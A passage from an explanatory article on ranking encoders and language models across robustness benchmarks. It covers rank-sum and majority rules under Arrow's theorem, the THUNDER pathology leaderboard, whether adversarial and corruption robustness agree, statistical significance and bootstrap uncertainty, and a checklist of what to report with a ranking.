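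Removing an encoder also changes the winner with the real scores above. MoCo v3 leads Barlow Twins 9 to 9.5, where lower is better. Without BYOL, MoCo v3 stays at 9 because it beats BYOL on every task, but Barlow Twins moves up one place on ImageNet and wins with 8.5. Which of the two is called "the most robust encoder" would then depend on whether the researchers included BYOL.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models by their average position on accuracy, speed and answer length, using a benchmark that covers 57 school and university subjects. In 44 of the subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two others.

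Another rule compares models two at a time, and the model that does better on most tests wins. A third model can't affect the result for a pair, but the results can form a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched over different sets of three measures.

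Arrow's theorem, from 1950, explains why no clever formula removes the difficulty. Suppose a rule takes only the order of the entrants on each test, and there are at least three entrants and two tests. The rule can't satisfy all of these conditions for every possible set of orders:

- It always produces a complete order without circles.
- If every test puts A above B, so does the final ranking.
- No single test decides every comparison.
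- The final order of A and B depends only on how the tests order A and B.

The rank sum breaks the last condition and majority comparison breaks the first. A rule can avoid this problem by using the actual scores, as the mean does, but then someone has to decide how much a point on one test is worth on another. The problem may also not arise if the tests happen to order the models in a suitable way. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority comparison works if, for example, the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked, this held for all 57 subjects. A benchmark organiser can run the same check before choosing a rule.

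### A live ranking by rank sum

THUNDER is a public benchmark of encoders for microscope images of tissue, and its main leaderboard uses a rank sum. *THUNDER* (Marza, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 encoders on 16 datasets. Most were trained on tissue images, but six, including two versions of DINOv2, were trained on everyday pictures.

The leaderboard adds ranks from six tests. Four measure performance on unaltered images: nearest-neighbour classification, linear heads, classification from 16 labelled examples per class, and segmentation. The fifth is calibration, which measures how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. The sixth is the drop in F1 score (which combines precision and recall) under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.0015, or about 0.4/255. The paper's description of the ranking leaves out segmentation, but the totals include it.

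Adversarial robustness therefore makes up one sixth of the total score, and corruption robustness isn't counted. Marza and colleagues measure how far colour changes, rotations and similar edits move the embeddings, but they leave this out of the ranking. A high rank is mainly evidence of good performance on clean images. In the online version (MICS Lab, 2025), CONCH 1.5 ranks ninth overall although its performance drops more under attack than any other encoder's, and PHIKON, which has the third-smallest drop, ranks eleventh.

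Ranking by the size of the drop also distorts the comparison, because an encoder that starts with a higher score can rank lower even if it ends up with about the same score under attack. H-OPTIMUS-1 has an F1 score of 83.3 with a linear head and loses 58.0 under attack. ViT-B/16, one of the everyday-image encoders, starts at 71.9 and loses 46.8. If the drops are in points and start from these scores, both end up at about 25. The board ranks H-OPTIMUS-1 seventeenth and ViT-B/16 twelfth on the adversarial test.

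Including the six everyday-image encoders also affects the order of the others, although all six are among the eight lowest-ranked overall. When they are included, HIBOU-L's total of 60 beats CONCH 1.5's 63. Removing them lowers the totals to 56 and 55, which puts CONCH 1.5 ahead. CONCH 1.5's total falls more because all six had beaten it under attack. UNI2-H ranks first either way, with a total of 16 to the runner-up's 27.

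MICS Lab has kept newer datasets in a separate table instead of adding them to the rank sum. That keeps the main ranking comparable over time, and other leaderboards could do the same.

### Whether adversarial and corruption rankings agree

A combined robustness score makes most sense if the encoders that resist attacks also cope with noise and blur. *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, a project by Parmar at the Indian Institute of Science, tested whether they do. It compared DINOv2-Large, DINOv2-Giant and MoCo v3-Large with heads trained on ImageNet. The table shows the results for DINOv2-Giant and MoCo v3-Large.

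| Test | DINOv2-Giant | MoCo v3-Large |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C accuracy | 78.73% | 48.81% |
| PGD, 1/255 | 12.12% | 5.98% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 3.28% | 3.88% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255, no batch normalisation in the head | 3.08% | 6.26% |

DINOv2-Giant leads by a wide margin on corruptions but falls slightly behind MoCo v3 under AutoAttack. Its lead under PGD seems to reflect a failure of the attack, since AutoAttack lowers DINOv2-Giant's accuracy by almost 9 points more than PGD does, but MoCo v3's by only 2 more. The scores also depend on the head. Removing one batch-normalisation layer from the head raised MoCo v3's accuracy under PGD from 5.98% to 11.32% while lowering its standard accuracy by only 1.78 points.

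The two results shouldn't carry equal weight, as they would in a rank sum, where the encoders would tie. A lead of 30 points on ImageNet-C would matter to anyone with imperfect photographs. MoCo v3's win under AutoAttack has little practical value because both encoders fail on more than 96% of images.

Across 326 image classifiers, Hesse and colleagues also found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to either corruptions or changes of style. With that many models, even a weak rank correlation of about 0.11 would have been significant. They attacked the models with FGSM and PGD and measured robustness as the share of standard accuracy each model kept, which largely removes the influence of standard accuracy. The order of adversarially trained encoders can also depend on the test, as it did for DynACL and ACL on CIFAR-10 with ordinary heads.

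Model rankings also differ from one type of corruption to another. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark of driving models, compares rankings using Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the number of model pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For 11 driving models, tau between the rankings on clean and corrupted images ranged from 0.85 under noise to 0.38 under snow, where 17 of the 55 pairs changed order.

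It is best to publish separate rankings for attacks, corruptions and natural shifts. An overall score is defensible when somebody has a particular use in mind and can say how serious each kind of failure would be.

### How large a lead has to be

Robust accuracy measured on a sample of n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy. At 50% accuracy, this is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images and 1.6 points for 1,000. When two encoders are tested on separate samples, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, or 0.7 and 2.2 points.

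Encoders in a benchmark are normally tested on the same images, which allows a more sensitive paired test. Suppose that out of 10,000 attacked images, A alone is right on 300 and B alone is right on 220. They are both right or both wrong on the rest, so those images don't help show which is better. A leads by 0.8 points, and the paired standard error is roughly √(300 + 220)/10,000, or 0.23 points. The lead is therefore about 3.5 standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. Someone who had only the two accuracies, both near 50%, would use a standard error of 0.7 points and wrongly conclude that the encoders might be equal.

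Parmar doesn't give the number of images tested, so it is unclear whether MoCo v3's lead of 0.60 points under AutoAttack is more than sampling error. The unpaired standard error would be about 0.12 points on the full 50,000 ImageNet validation images, far smaller than the lead. On 1,000 images it would be about 0.8 points, and a lead of this size could easily be due to chance.

Comparing many pairs of encoders produces some false winners. The 23 encoders in THUNDER form 253 pairs, so if all of them were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still produce about 13 significant differences on each dataset. For nearest-neighbour and linear classification, Marza and colleagues compare the encoders image by image and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. The rank sum doesn't use the results of these tests, so it gives different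 ranks to encoders that don't differ significantly.

A bootstrap shows how uncertain the ranking is. The tester draws perhaps a thousand new samples from the test images, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the whole ranking for each one. In *GWMDriveVLA*, the model that led on clean images also had the best average over nine corruptions in 77% of such samples. Reporting that percentage is more honest than just ranking the model first.

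None of these methods accounts for variation between pre-training runs. Training five heads on the same encoder file shows how much results vary with the head's training, but not how much they would vary if the developers pre-trained the encoder again with a different random seed. Çağatan and colleagues used one official file per method and had to train their own ImageNet heads for Barlow Twins and VICReg, which lowered accuracy by about 2%.

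If each method's scores vary across pre-training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two methods with one run each has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Testing on more images doesn't reduce this, but averaging five runs of each method lowers it to 0.6. Few laboratories can pre-train a large encoder five times, but they could do so with small encoders and publish the spread.

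The same method can score differently depending on how long the encoder is trained. MoCo v3 averages 35.7% under attack on ImageNet after 100 epochs, 38.8% after 300 and 40.5% after 1,000. The 100-epoch version would rank fourth in the table of eight instead of first.

Claims that one training method produces more robust encoders than another must account for variation between training runs, but someone choosing a particular checkpoint to download can ignore it because that checkpoint won't change. Tuning is another source of error, since better fine-tuning settings can nearly eliminate a published lead.

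### What to report with a ranking

- Give every score that went into the ranking, with accuracy on ordinary images beside each one. If the ranking uses percentages lost, also rank the encoders by the accuracy that remains.
- List each attack with its norm, budget, unit and number of steps. Combine attacks within the same budget image by image, as AutoAttack does, and don't average strong attacks with weak ones.
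- State the rule and the weights, and choose them before seeing the results. Show the order under at least one other rule, and name the encoders on the Pareto front.
- For a rank sum, remove each encoder in turn and report any change in the order of the rest.
- Keep attacks, corruptions and natural shifts in separate rankings. If there is also an overall score, explain which use it is meant for.
- Give the number of test images, use paired comparisons with a correction for the number of pairs, and give joint places to encoders that the test can't separate.
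- Specify what was repeated to get the error bars: the sampling of images, the training of the head, or the pre-training of the encoder.
- Publish a file that records, for every image and attack, whether each system was right. Other people can then apply their own weights, add an encoder or run a paired test without repeating the attacks.
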